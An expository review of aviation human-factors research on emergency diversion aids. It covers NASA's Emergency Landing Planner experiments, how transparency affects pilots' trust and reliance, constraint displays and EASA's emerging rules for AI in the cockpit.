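*The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment*, by Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues, describes a 2010 test in which five crews of airline pilots tried the planner in a full-motion simulator. Each crew flew 16 combinations of emergency and aid, with damage to a wing or the tail. The aid was the full planner, a ranked list of airports without routes, or a list of nearby airports grouped by runway length. The planner listed options from lowest to highest risk, with codes for the main concerns, such as "RL" for runway length, but did not display probabilities.

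In mild weather, the planner did not measurably improve performance. A large airport nearby was usually the best choice, and crews could find it without help. In bad weather, crews generally decided faster with the planner. In a few difficult cases, crews with the simplest list took more than 20 minutes, while crews with the planner took four or five.

Several crews chose Colorado Springs, which had a 13,000-foot runway, even though the planner ranked it low because of blowing snow, one-mile visibility and a strong crosswind. Almost all of them lost control and crashed. The top-ranked airport had only a 7,000-foot runway but offered good visibility and a strong headwind, and the crews who went there generally landed safely.

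A ranking shows which option is better but not by how much. The first and fifth options might differ by one percentage point or by sixty, and a pilot who assumes the gap is small may see no harm in choosing a lower-ranked option with a longer runway. *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) suggests that the crews might not have chosen such risky diversions if they had known the extent of the risk.

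The crews sometimes had good reasons to differ from the planner. They considered the roughness of the terrain near the approach, which the planner's risk calculation left out. The researchers also concluded that the planner needed to give crosswinds more weight for aircraft with limited rudder control. A better display would therefore have to help pilots recognise when the planner was right and when it had missed something.

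### What the percentage means

For their study, Ho and colleagues added a statement of the chance of success, such as 34 per cent. This was the planner's estimate of the chance that the pilot would complete the approach and landing on the first attempt in the current conditions. It did not mean a 66 per cent chance of crashing, because a pilot who cannot see the runway in time can go around, which means climbing away and trying again, or fly to another airport. The researchers explained this during training because pilots could easily misread the number.

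The chance of landing within two attempts can be much higher than the chance of landing on the first. If each attempt had a 55 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of landing within two would be 1 − 0.45², or about 80 per cent. In practice, the fog that prevented a landing on the first attempt would probably still be there for the second, so the true figure would be lower.

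The percentage also leaves out the consequences of failure. Two airports might both score 55 per cent, one because of low cloud and the other because of a short runway. A failed attempt at the first would probably waste some time and fuel, but at the second the aircraft might run off the end of the runway. The planner's original formulas for expected deaths treated failure as the loss of everyone on board. A pilot who interpreted the new percentage the same way might take a serious risk elsewhere to avoid a likely go-around.

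The colours on the display could encourage this mistake. Ho and colleagues divided the percentages into five bands:

| Chance of landing on the first attempt | Rating | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | Excellent | Blue |
| 76–89% | Good | Green |
| 56–75% | Fair | Yellow |
| 41–55% | Poor | Orange |
| 40% or less | Unacceptable | Red |

Red in a cockpit normally means that the crew must act immediately, but here it could mark an airport where the most likely problem was having to make a second approach.

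### Three levels of transparency

Adding a probability or a reason makes an aid more transparent, meaning that it shows more of what it is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, treat these as three levels of transparency. They adapted the levels from Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand what it means and predict what will happen next.

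| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the system doing or proposing? | Divert to Pueblo |
| 2 | Why? | The cloud is too low at the nearest airport |
| 3 | What does it expect to happen? | An 85 per cent chance of landing on the first attempt |

Level 3 also includes any uncertainty in the prediction. A display can include one level without the others. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its expected result, without the reasons.

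Transparency is not expected to increase trust in every case. If a display reveals that a system is unreliable, operators should trust the system less. A rise in average trust is therefore not enough to show that the display works.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues that tested the transparency levels one by one. Participants watched for threats in a virtual environment while monitoring a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Adding predictions, such as the robot's arrival time, to a display that already showed its actions and reasons significantly increased trust. Participants also anticipated the robot's actions better, as expected given that the display now showed this information. Their workload did not change. Adding marks to show uncertainty brought no further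 benefit.

The planner studies added the levels in a different order, with the predicted outcome before the reasons. Researchers can therefore measure the effect of a prediction by itself, but not the effect of reasons without a prediction.

### Trust in the planner's advice

Ho and colleagues had 12 airline pilots work through six diversions around Denver on slides. For each diversion, the planner offered five options in random order so that pilots could not simply copy its ranking. Every display included the weather, a map, the runway details and ratings of the airport's facilities. One display had no evaluation from the planner, a second added the chance of success, and a third also rated the route, approach and runway separately and gave a reason for each rating. For example, it might rate a runway unacceptable because the crosswind was too strong. Each pilot used each display for two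 diversions.

After each pair, pilots rated their trust in the planner by agreeing or disagreeing with seven statements. Average trust rose with each addition, and the overall effect was significant, but only the first and third displays differed reliably from each other. The study therefore shows that a probability and reasons together increased trust, but not whether the probability alone would have done so or whether the reasons added to its effect.

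The increase was also limited to certain kinds of trust. With the fullest display, pilots agreed more strongly that they would be comfortable relying on the planner's recommendations in future and that they would want it for a very hard task. They were not significantly more comfortable letting it decide for them, which is a sensible distinction for an aid meant to advise.

Pilots did not rate the fuller displays as significantly more transparent. Ho and colleagues think they should have asked for these ratings at the end, once pilots had seen all three displays. Pilots who rated the planner as more transparent tended to trust it more, but the correlation of 0.48 accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in trust.

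All 12 pilots preferred the display with reasons, and one reported that it helped him catch something he would have missed. Their rated workload was lowest with the probability alone, but the difference was not significant. Ho and colleagues suspect that some pilots relied on the probability and spent less effort on the rest of the information. If so, the reasons may have been useful partly because they drew pilots' attention back to the details.

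### When the pilot knew more than the planner

In three of the six diversions, the planner had all the relevant information. In the other three, the pilots had information that the planner lacked, for example that a passenger was seriously ill. The planner might then recommend an airport with a safe runway but poor medical facilities.

Pilots ranked the five options using everything they knew, and the researchers compared each ranking with the planner's. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. With five options, swapping two neighbours lowers the usual measure from 1 to 0.9.

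| | No evaluation | Probability | Probability and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner had all the facts | 0.5 | 0.783 | 0.75 |
| Planner lacked facts the pilot had | 0.2 | 0.158 | 0.417 |

Pilots agreed with the planner significantly less when it lacked important facts, with an average correlation of 0.26 in those cases and 0.67 in the others. The pilots were therefore not following it blindly, but this was an easy test. The researchers had told them that the planner ignored passengers and airport facilities, and an alert gave the reason for each diversion. An error caused by an old weather report would have been much harder to spot.

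The figure of 0.417 worried Ho and colleagues. When the display gave reasons, pilots' rankings seemed to move towards the planner's in cases where the pilots should have disagreed with it. The researchers suggest that the explanations may have been too convincing and caused over-trust. But the differences between the three displays in these cases were not statistically significant, and each figure in the table comes from only about a dozen rankings. The mix of emergencies could also have produced the jump.

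A second comparison adds a little support for the worry. The researchers combined all the pilots' answers into a consensus ranking for each diversion. When the planner lacked facts, the average correlation between individual pilots' rankings and this consensus was 0.715 when pilots saw no evaluation, 0.650 when they saw the probability and 0.475 when they also saw the reasons. Seeing the reasons may therefore have moved pilots towards the planner and away from what pilots generally thought best. These differences were not significant either, and the consensus came from the same 12 pilots, so it was not an independent measure of the right answer.

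The explanations may have been accurate even if the effect is real. A display could correctly rate a runway as excellent because it is long and dry, but omit the distance to the nearest hospital. Describing in detail the factors that the planner considered may make it easier to forget those it did not. A line such as "Passengers' medical needs not considered" might help, although the study did not test this.

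Showing the probability alone was associated with higher agreement when the planner had all the facts, but not when it lacked some. This pattern is more encouraging because well-placed trust would produce it, but with so few rankings, it could also be due to chance.

### Diverting six aircraft from the ground

NASA later built the planner's method into the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, a tool for ground staff who would help airliners with smaller crews. Moving the tool out of the cockpit also avoided the slow and costly certification of airliner equipment that Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues had warned about. They had also warned that manufacturers could face extra liability, because it was unclear how to verify that the planner would always give the best advice.

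Two years after the slide study, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested the new tool in a realistic ground station (*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*). Twelve pilots each worked through six scenarios, diverting six aircraft under time pressure in each. The planner recommended one runway per aircraft, and pilots could ask it to evaluate others. As before, they saw no evaluation, a probability of landing on the first attempt, or that probability with reasons. The best option had an 80 to 100 per cent chance of success for half of the aircraft and a 40 to 65 per cent chance for the rest, which the researchers called high-risk. The planner always recommended the best option its calculations could find.

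When pilots saw no evaluation, logs recorded them checking the recommended airport's weather or approach charts in 62 to 65 per cent of cases. When they saw a probability, with or without reasons, this fell significantly, to between 28 and 44 per cent. Adding reasons changed little.

The pilots also looked at the weather or the planner's evaluations for other airports:

| Looked at alternatives | No evaluation | Probability | Probability and reasons |
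|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk aircraft | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High-risk aircraft | 73% | 76% | 78% |

A good probability roughly halved pilots' search for alternatives, but a poor one did not reduce it. Sadler and colleagues suggest that pilots believed the planner's estimate of the risk but not that it had found the best airport. The researchers found this puzzling.

A simpler explanation, however, is that a search is more worthwhile when the planner gives an airport a lower probability, even for a pilot who largely trusts the planner. If an airport has a 95 per cent chance, no alternative can be more than 5 percentage points better, but if it has a 50 per cent chance, another airport could be up to 50 points better. The display could make some of these searches unnecessary by also showing the probability for the second-best airport.

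Looking at alternatives was not always an independent check, because pilots could do it by asking the planner to evaluate another airport. A flaw in the planner's risk formula would then affect both results. Checking the weather and charts could reveal more, but pilots did this less often once they saw a percentage.

The time pilots saved was valuable because they had six aircraft to divert. But the experiment included no recommendations that were wrong by the planner's own standard, so it cannot show whether pilots skipped only unnecessary checks. If the planner had calculated a 95 per cent chance from an hour-old weather report and fog had since covered the runway, a pilot who relied on that number instead of checking the weather would miss the fog.

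Lyons, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design*, analyse the trust ratings from the same experiment, though they count 13 pilots instead of 12. Pilots trusted the display most when it gave the probability and reasons, and least when it gave no evaluation. The overall effect was significant, which supports the earlier study in a more realistic setting. However, pilots trusted the plain display less when they had already used a fuller one, so part of the gap may reflect disappointment at losing information.

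### Conflicting accounts of agreement

It is less clear whether transparency made pilots accept more of the planner's advice. Sadler and colleagues found no statistically significant effect, although they state in their abstract that agreement rose with transparency and in their conclusion describe its role as significant. Pilots accepted between 73 and 95 per cent of recommendations, depending on the display and the risk, so there was limited room for an increase.

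The paper also gives opposite accounts of the effect of risk. According to the results section, pilots accepted recommendations more often when the risk was higher, but according to the discussion, they accepted them less often for high-risk aircraft (73 to 86 per cent) than for low-risk ones (79 to 95 per cent). The discussion is probably right, because it gives the percentages and fits the pilots' greater interest in alternatives. The overall difference between high and low risk was statistically significant.

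The number of pilots who accepted every recommendation gives a further clue:

| Accepted every recommendation | No evaluation | Probability | Probability and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk aircraft | 5 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| High-risk aircraft | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

When the best option was poor, only two pilots accepted all the planner's advice after seeing its reasons. Perhaps the reasons gave them something specific to disagree with, such as a crosswind they thought they could handle. This would be the opposite of the over-trust that Ho and colleagues feared, but the evidence for either effect is weak.

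It is also unclear whether the pilots were right to reject the planner's advice. The planner calculated that every alternative was riskier, but an experienced pilot might have known something that the calculations left out. The researchers had no independent assessment of which airport was best, so they could not tell good judgement from disuse, the rejection of correct advice.

### Letting operators change the priorities

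Later work on the ground station let operators correct the planner when it lacked important information or had the wrong priorities. *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, by Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, describes a version in which the planner accounts for fuel, distance and available services as well as risk. Operators choose a type of emergency, and the planner applies a preset weight to each factor. Operators can see the weights, change them and run the search again.

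In a medical emergency, the planner gave extra weight to arrival time and to the distance from the airport to a hospital. In one case it recommended Cheyenne, which had a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport. Denver's airport was closer to the aircraft but farther from a trauma centre.

An example with invented scores shows how the weights can change the result. Each airport gets a score out of 10 for each factor, and the planner multiplies each score by that factor's weight and adds up the products.

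| | Cheyenne | Denver |
|---|---|---|
| Score for nearby medical care | 9 | 6 |
| Score for arrival time | 6 | 8 |
| Total if medical care counts three times as much | 33 | 26 |
| Total if arrival time counts three times as much | 27 | 30 |

An operator who can change the weights can see how much the recommendation depends on them. If Cheyenne stays first under any reasonable weights, she has a better reason to accept the recommendation, although a mistake in the scores could still mislead her. If a slight change puts Denver first, the choice depends on her judgement about the patient.

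The display also replaced some abstract scores with quantities that operators could check, such as distances in nautical miles. An operator can check whether a hospital is three miles from an airport more easily than she can check a score of 9.

Brandt and colleagues had four airline dispatchers and two pilots use the station with and without the new features, which included electronic checklists as well as visible weights. Each participant followed up to 30 aircraft and made about six diversions in each condition. Every participant preferred the new features. Participants' confidence that they had chosen appropriate diversions was significantly higher with the features (7.8 out of 9) than without them (6.3). But their willingness to rely on the planner without hesitation hardly changed (5.7 with the features and 5.2 without).

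With only six participants, the study could have missed a real change in reliance. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of predicted outcomes, because the planner's ratings and reasons for each airport appeared in both conditions. Greater confidence could mean the operators made better decisions or only that they felt more involved in them.

Adjustable weights could make bad decisions more convincing. An operator who already favours Denver could change the weights until the planner recommends it, and then treat the recommendation as independent support. However, the participants were reluctant to let the planner choose diversions for them, and one commented that it still needed "TLC to be trusted".

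## Whether seeing predictions leads to better-placed trust

The NASA experiments showed that predicted results can raise pilots' trust in an aid, but not whether predictions help operators catch its mistakes. There is a plausible argument that they should:

1. An operator can judge a prediction faster than she can check the algorithm behind it.
2. When the advice is wrong, its prediction looks different from those that accompany good advice.
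3. Operators compare predictions with what they already know.
4. They will therefore accept good advice and reject bad advice, so their reliance will follow the aid's reliability.

Suppose an aid advises a pilot to leave a leaking hydraulic system running and predicts that the fluid will last until landing, 40 minutes away. The gauge reads 60 per cent and is falling by 2 points a minute, so she can work out that the fluid will run out in 30 minutes and reject the advice without knowing how the software arrived at it.

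Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) reason similarly in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. An operator who sees only recommendations must judge them by the aid's track record. If she also sees how the aid expects conditions to affect each option, she can judge each recommendation separately. But each of the first three steps can fail even when the others hold.

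### Judging a prediction quickly

Operators can quickly judge a prediction about something they can see or estimate themselves, such as fuel or distance. A predicted 95 per cent chance of a safe landing is harder to judge because they have no gauge to compare it with.

Operators also need to know what a predicted number includes. In *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), 32 professional pilots used a prototype diversion aid in a flight simulator. The aid displayed a table of the flying time to each nearby airport and the fuel that would remain on arrival. Only three pilots wondered why the aid recommended a particular airport, but 17 wanted to know what its evaluations covered. One question was whether the remaining fuel included the final reserve, which crews must plan not to use. If an aid predicts 50 minutes of fuel on arrival and 30 of those minutes are reserve,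 the crew has only 20 minutes to spare, and a pilot who guesses wrong about the reserve will misjudge the prediction.

### Correct predictions, wrong advice

The main objection to the argument is that a prediction can be correct when the advice is wrong. Suppose a passenger on an airliner has just had a heart attack, but the diversion aid has no information about passengers. It recommends the nearest airport with a long runway and accurately predicts a 95 per cent chance of a safe landing. However, that airport has no hospital nearby, while another, five minutes farther away and just as safe for landing, is close to a cardiac unit. Nothing in the prediction shows that the aid has recommended the wrong airport.

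A high predicted chance of success could even make it harder for operators to notice that an aid has overlooked something. An aid that ranks airports by the chance of a safe landing will show its highest figure beside its first choice. This follows from how the aid ranks airports, so the figure is no evidence that the aid considered everything that matters.

A prediction helps more if it looks odd much more often when the advice is wrong than when the advice is right. The table compares two imaginary aids, each right on 75 of 100 occasions.

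| | Predictions reveal most errors | Predictions unrelated to errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice with an odd prediction | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Right advice with an odd prediction | 5 of 75 | 3 of 75 |
| Chance that advice is wrong if the prediction looks odd | 75% | 25% |
| Chance that advice is wrong if it looks normal | 12.5% | 25% |

With the first of the two aids, an operator who rejects advice whenever the prediction looks odd will be right 85 times in 100 instead of 75, if rejecting wrong advice leads her to the right choice. She learns nothing from the second aid's predictions. When a passenger's health determines the best airport, an aid with no information about passengers is like the second one.

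One reply is that the pilot knows about the passenger and can see that the number concerns only the landing. Pilots in the first NASA planner study did depart from the planner's ranking in such cases, but the researchers had told them what it did not account for. Designers could also have the display predict something more relevant. If it showed that the passenger would reach a hospital 90 minutes after landing, the mistake would be obvious, but this works only for needs that the designers foresaw.

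Zhang and colleagues tested pilots using an aid with a similar gap in its information. About an hour before they were due to land at Hamburg, the pilots learned that a power failure had closed the airport. The aid recommended Hanover, which had suitable weather and good ground connections to Hamburg. But it did not account for traffic, and many other aircraft bound for Hamburg would also divert to Hanover. In the real event on which the scenario was based, Hanover had filled up.

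The researchers had told the pilots that the aid considered only what appeared in its table. Even so, six of the eight pilots who saw recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight who had the table without AI support. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although its size is very uncertain with such small groups. Both groups could see the predicted flying times and fuel, so the predictions alone were not enough to mislead pilots. The recommendations, or the coloured highlights that came with them, seem to have caused the difference.

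A prediction can also fail to expose wrong advice when both come from the same faulty model. If a sensor overstates the fuel on board by a tonne, an aid may recommend an airport that is out of range and predict a comfortable reserve on arrival. The prediction agrees with the advice, but it is not independent evidence for it because both rely on the same fuel reading. To catch the error, the pilot needs separate information, such as her own record of the fuel burned since take-off.

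### When the errors are in plain sight

An operator who has the information to catch a mistake still has to use it. Gegoff and colleagues gave people the chance to do so with a version of the Recommender, the program that proposes one of two uninhabited vehicles for each mission. Their 193 participants, students and members of the public, each completed 120 missions. The program was right 90 per cent of the time for about half of them and 65 per cent of the time for the rest.

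All participants saw the program's final scores for each vehicle, including its travel time, its fuel consumption and how easily others could detect it. Half also saw the projected effects behind these scores, for example that a thunderstorm would add 14 minutes to a journey. When the program made a mistake, it left out one of these effects or got its size wrong, which could lead it to recommend the wrong vehicle. The advice and the projection therefore came from the same faulty calculation. But a map and a list of alerts on the same screen showed the true effects, so participants could find the mistake by comparing the projection with them.

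Participants chose a vehicle and judged whether the program's information was accurate. Sometimes the information was wrong but the recommendation was right. When the recommendation was right, the researchers counted a success only if participants accepted it and correctly judged the information's accuracy.

| | Final scores only | Scores and projected effects |
|---|---|---|
| Success when the recommendation was right | 88% | 94% |
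| Time to reach a correct decision | 18.0 s | 13.5 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 57.6 | 53.0 |

All three differences were statistically significant. They also complicate the claim that operators can judge a prediction without seeing what it is based on. A final score, such as a travel time of 34 minutes, was itself a prediction, but participants who saw only final scores were slower and less accurate. The projected effects probably helped because participants could check each one against the map.

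The benefit was greatest with the less reliable program. Participants who saw only the final scores succeeded significantly less often with the 65 per cent program than with the 90 per cent one, but reliability made no significant difference among those who also saw the projected effects. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the extra information prevented disuse, the rejection of good advice. Their measure doesn't quite show this, because a participant who accepted the right vehicle but misjudged the information also counted as failing. The less reliable program gave inaccurate information more often, so some of the improvement may have come from participants spotting inaccuracies rather than accepting more good advice.

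Seeing the projected effects did not help participants reject wrong advice. With the 90 per cent program, participants rejected 65 per cent of the wrong advice when they saw the effects and 67 per cent when they did not. With the 65 per cent program, those who saw the effects rejected 76 per cent. The researchers suspect that people checked the display less closely when the program was usually right, but they did not track where participants looked.

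Checking a reliable program less can be a sensible use of attention. The 90 per cent program gave inaccurate information on 12 of the 120 missions. Even if all 12 recommendations had been wrong, a participant who accepted 35 per cent of them would have made about four mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each mistake does.

Participants trusted the more reliable program more, giving it an average rating of 3.1 out of 5 when it was 90 per cent reliable and 2.3 when it was 65 per cent reliable. Seeing the projected effects had no significant influence on trust, and ratings followed reliability about equally closely with or without them. Participants learned after every mission whether the program had been right, so they could judge its overall reliability without extra information. Predictions might affect trust more where such feedback is rare, as it is for pilots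 who seldom divert.

Gegoff and colleagues knew of two earlier experiments that varied both reliability and transparency. In one, with drone swarms, transparency improved participants' use of the advice and raised their trust. These effects did not depend on whether the automation was 70 or 90 per cent reliable. In the other, participants monitored soldiers and a robot that was 67 or 100 per cent reliable. They trusted the more reliable robot more, but transparency made no difference.

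### More good advice accepted, but no more errors caught

Tatasciore and colleagues also varied transparency in their experiment on confidence labels. Each student completed 100 missions with a sparse display and 100 with a full one. The sparse display showed how much each factor mattered. The full display added the program's comparison of the two vehicles and the projected effects of the conditions.

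| | Sparse display | Full display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time to reach a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Every difference except the one for wrong advice was statistically significant. Overall, the students' share of correct choices rose from 82.5 to 86.5 per cent. The sparse display therefore seems to have added almost nothing to the 83 per cent they had managed in practice without the program. (The comparison is rough, because there were only 20 practice missions and they came first.)

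With the full display, students accepted more right advice but no more wrong advice. A stronger tendency to agree would by itself have increased both, so they must have become better at telling right advice from wrong. Their sensitivity, the measure of this ability in signal detection theory, rose from 1.81 to 2.15. But they also leaned further towards agreement, from −0.25 to −0.39 on a scale where zero means no lean. This offset the improvement that greater sensitivity should have made in catching errors. On the average figures, the same gain in sensitivity without the extra lean would have raised the share of wrong advice they rejected to about 77 per cent.

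Leaning towards agreement is not necessarily over-trust. When an aid is right three-quarters of the time, as the Recommender was here, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the lean that produces the most correct choices is

ln(0.25 ÷ 0.75) ÷ sensitivity = −1.10 ÷ 2.15 ≈ −0.51

The students, at −0.39, were still slightly too sceptical by this standard, though the full display had moved them closer to it. But if accepting wrong advice did three times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the best lean would be zero, and the full display would have moved students in the wrong direction.

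The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from predictions, because the full display added reasons and projections together.

### Reviews and a naval task

The wider literature is broadly favourable to transparency. Tatasciore and colleagues cite reviews by Bhaskara and by van de Merwe, and a meta-analysis by Sargent, which found that transparency can improve the use of advice without slowing people down or adding to their workload. But average accuracy can improve solely because people accept more good advice, as happened in Tatasciore and colleagues' own experiment. Two earlier studies by members of the same group also found that people became more inclined to agree with the advice. In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, more transparency made people worse at telling right advice from wrong, and they rejected less of the wrong advice.

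Transparency sometimes has little effect of any kind. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) had online participants steer a ship on a simplified radar screen among six others. One of the six was hunting or shadowing the participant's ship, and participants had to identify that ship by watching how the six responded to their moves. An accurate but imperfect aid highlighted the most likely suspect. Half the participants also saw a written explanation of why the aid had chosen that ship.

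The aid made participants faster and more accurate, but the explanation had only limited effects on their performance. The task was demanding because participants had to remember how several ships had moved over many turns. Patton and colleagues had warned that reading an explanation could take attention away from the task. The Recommender's projections appeared mostly as symbols and bars, which may be easier to take in than text.

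The explanation also described what the suspect had already done. A prediction might have been more useful, for example that the suspect would probably turn left if the participant did. The participant could have tested this on her next move.

### Showing the limits of safe action

Designers can avoid wrong recommendations by using a constraint display, which shows the limits on what an operator can safely do and leaves the choice to her. Reitsma's displays worked partly this way, marking where a damaged aircraft could no longer go. *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight* (Friesen, Borst and colleagues, 2022) compared a constraint display with one that gave advice.

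Eight helicopter pilots flew a simulator from target to target, taking the shortest path around areas of bad weather. They had a limited amount of reserve fuel for detours. Each pilot used three displays:

- **Plain map:** the helicopter, the targets and the bad weather.
- **Advice display:** the same map with one recommended route and the extra distance it would take.
- **Constraint display:** the same map with every safe turning point shaded, and rings to show how many extra kilometres a turn at each point would add.

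Both aids covered only routes with a single turn. On some legs, pilots could save distance by turning twice and flying through a gap between two areas of bad weather. On others, a new area of bad weather appeared on the map, but the aids' calculations left it out. The table shows how many of the eight pilots chose the best route.

| | Plain map | Advice display | Constraint display |
|---|---|---|---|
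| Better route with two turns | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| New weather ignored by the aid | 6 | 4 | 7 |

The difference between displays was statistically significant for the two-turn route, but not for the new weather once the researchers had corrected for the number of tests they ran.

In the two-turn case, the predicted distance was correct for the recommended route but gave pilots no sign that a better route existed, so this was another correct prediction attached to poor advice. In the other case, the recommended route ran visibly through bad weather, and the pilots knew it was wrong. They flew around the weather, but half of them went the longer way, on the side the aid had suggested. A count of accepted and rejected advice would have recorded these pilots as rejecting the advice, although it seems to have influenced them.

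The new weather also affected pilots' judgement of their fuel. Of the seven pilots whose estimates the researchers could use, three wrongly expected to complete the leg when they had the advice display, compared with one with the constraint display and none with the plain map. When no unexpected weather appeared, the predicted distances helped. Pilots with the advice display never overestimated how far their fuel would take them on the rest of the course, but they did so four times with the plain map and five times with the constraint display.

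The pilots still preferred the advice display, particularly when new weather had made its advice wrong. Friesen and colleagues suggest that pilots may have valued its convenience or not realised their decisions were worse. Users' preference for a display therefore does not reliably show whether it improves their judgement.

The constraint display did much less harm than the advice display, but it was no better than the plain map. Pilots chose the best route in 14 of the 16 difficult cases with both the constraint display and the plain map. Some found the rings hard to learn and thought they required too much calculation. A pilot could solve most of these problems by looking at the map, so a constraint display could add little. It might be more useful when the limits are harder to see, as they are after a hydraulic failure.

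### Helping pilots to think ahead

Another approach helps pilots form their own plan before they see any advice. Zhang and colleagues call this forward reasoning, where a pilot works from the situation towards a choice, as opposed to backward reasoning, where she starts from a recommendation and looks for reasons to reject it. Their "continuous support" highlights possible problems at nearby airports throughout a normal flight, so that she already has a plan if something goes wrong. In an emergency, the highlights adjust to the type of problem, but the aid still makes no recommendations. A combined version gives highlights before an emergency and recommendations once one begins.

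When Hamburg closed, these versions led fewer pilots to overlook the traffic at Hanover than recommendations alone:

| Version of the aid | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Table without AI support | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

The differences among the three AI versions could easily be due to chance. Continuous support also had its own problem. It marked slightly wet runways at Berlin and some other airports in red, although pilots considered this much water harmless. Several pilots found the colour hard to ignore, which is a milder form of the reliance on colour that Reitsma observed.

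The pilots' spoken reasoning gives some support to the idea that thinking independently matters. Only two pilots in the recommendations group took account of the traffic, and both were among the three in that group who had set the recommendations aside and looked for options themselves. Perhaps these two were simply more careful, but the difference within the group shows that operators do not always compare advice with their own knowledge.

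Thinking ahead also sometimes saved time. In another scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. Pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds sooner on average than pilots with recommendations alone, although the evidence for this difference was weak. Many had already planned to use Casablanca in an urgent case, and the recommendation confirmed their plan. Planning ahead did not help when Hamburg closed, because pilots had mostly prepared for emergencies that required a quick landing.

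The Casablanca scenario also shows that it can be hard to tell which advice is wrong. Four pilots consulted beforehand preferred Faro or a return to Tenerife, so the researchers expected participants to disagree with the aid. But 31 of the 32 pilots in the experiment chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight without AI support, mainly because it was about ten minutes closer. If the researchers had scored Casablanca as a mistake, they would have counted independent judgement as over-reliance.

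Some pilots edited the aid's criteria when it did not recommend the airport they preferred. If that airport then ranked first, they took the result as confirmation of their choice, which is the main danger of letting operators adjust the priorities.

### What pilots think of AI-based aids

Pilots in Zhang and colleagues' study were more interested in information than in advice. Thirty of the 32 said the aid's main benefit was bringing together facts they would otherwise have to collect from several sources. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or saw no use for them. All the pilots accepted the highlights, though seven stressed that these had to make sense.

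Several pilots suggested that the aid should hold back its recommendation until they had reached their own decision. One compared this to good practice between crew members. A captain who announces a preference first may get agreement from the first officer instead of an independent opinion.

*Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design* (Saunders, Blundell and colleagues, 2026) reports that four professional pilots were also cautious about a system that acts for them. They evaluated an assistant that carries out an engine-shutdown checklist when one pilot is incapacitated. The display counts down to each action, so the remaining pilot can see what the assistant is about to do and stop it. The pilots considered turning off an engine's master switch too significant to leave to the assistant alone. They disliked its spoken commentary, mainly because it could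 mask other important sounds. Four pilots are too few to show how crews in general would rely on such a system.

A wider survey by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI. Average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, according to Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation*. Respondents had not used the systems, so the score measures their attitude to the systems rather than their reliance on them.

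### European requirements for AI in the cockpit

EASA is writing rules for AI in aviation, but the detailed requirements were still proposals in September 2026. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes four levels of AI according to its relationship with the people who use it:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information without influencing decisions |
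| 1 | Helps people to gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | Works with people, and decides or acts under their oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time |

A diversion aid that only makes recommendations would presumably be at Level 1. An assistant that carries out a checklist while a pilot watches would be at Level 2.

EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, partly in response to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular parts of aviation. In June 2026 the agency also released draft guidance that extends to Level 3.

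EASA acknowledges that operators may trust AI too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough to prevent this. Its framework calls for a workable human role, with suitable training, alerts and ways to override the system. It also calls for information about the system's purpose, limitations, assumptions and outputs, in as much detail as the situation requires. In the heart-attack example, the crew would need to know that the aid's recommendations don't account for passengers' health.

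The agency suggests questions that regulators could ask manufacturers, including what the system should not be used for, whether tests covered abnormal and unusual conditions, and whether the expected human role is realistic in those conditions. A manufacturer could gather evidence on the last point by giving pilots accurate predictions with wrong advice and counting how often they notice the error.

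Developers are already building aids of this kind. Ryan reports that FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial, was one of ten finalists in an EASA competition in September 2026. It is named after a decision method that many airlines teach, in which crews establish the facts, list their options and weigh the risks and benefits before deciding. The system helps crews compare options and identify what is uncertain, and Kairós says it leaves the decision to the pilot.
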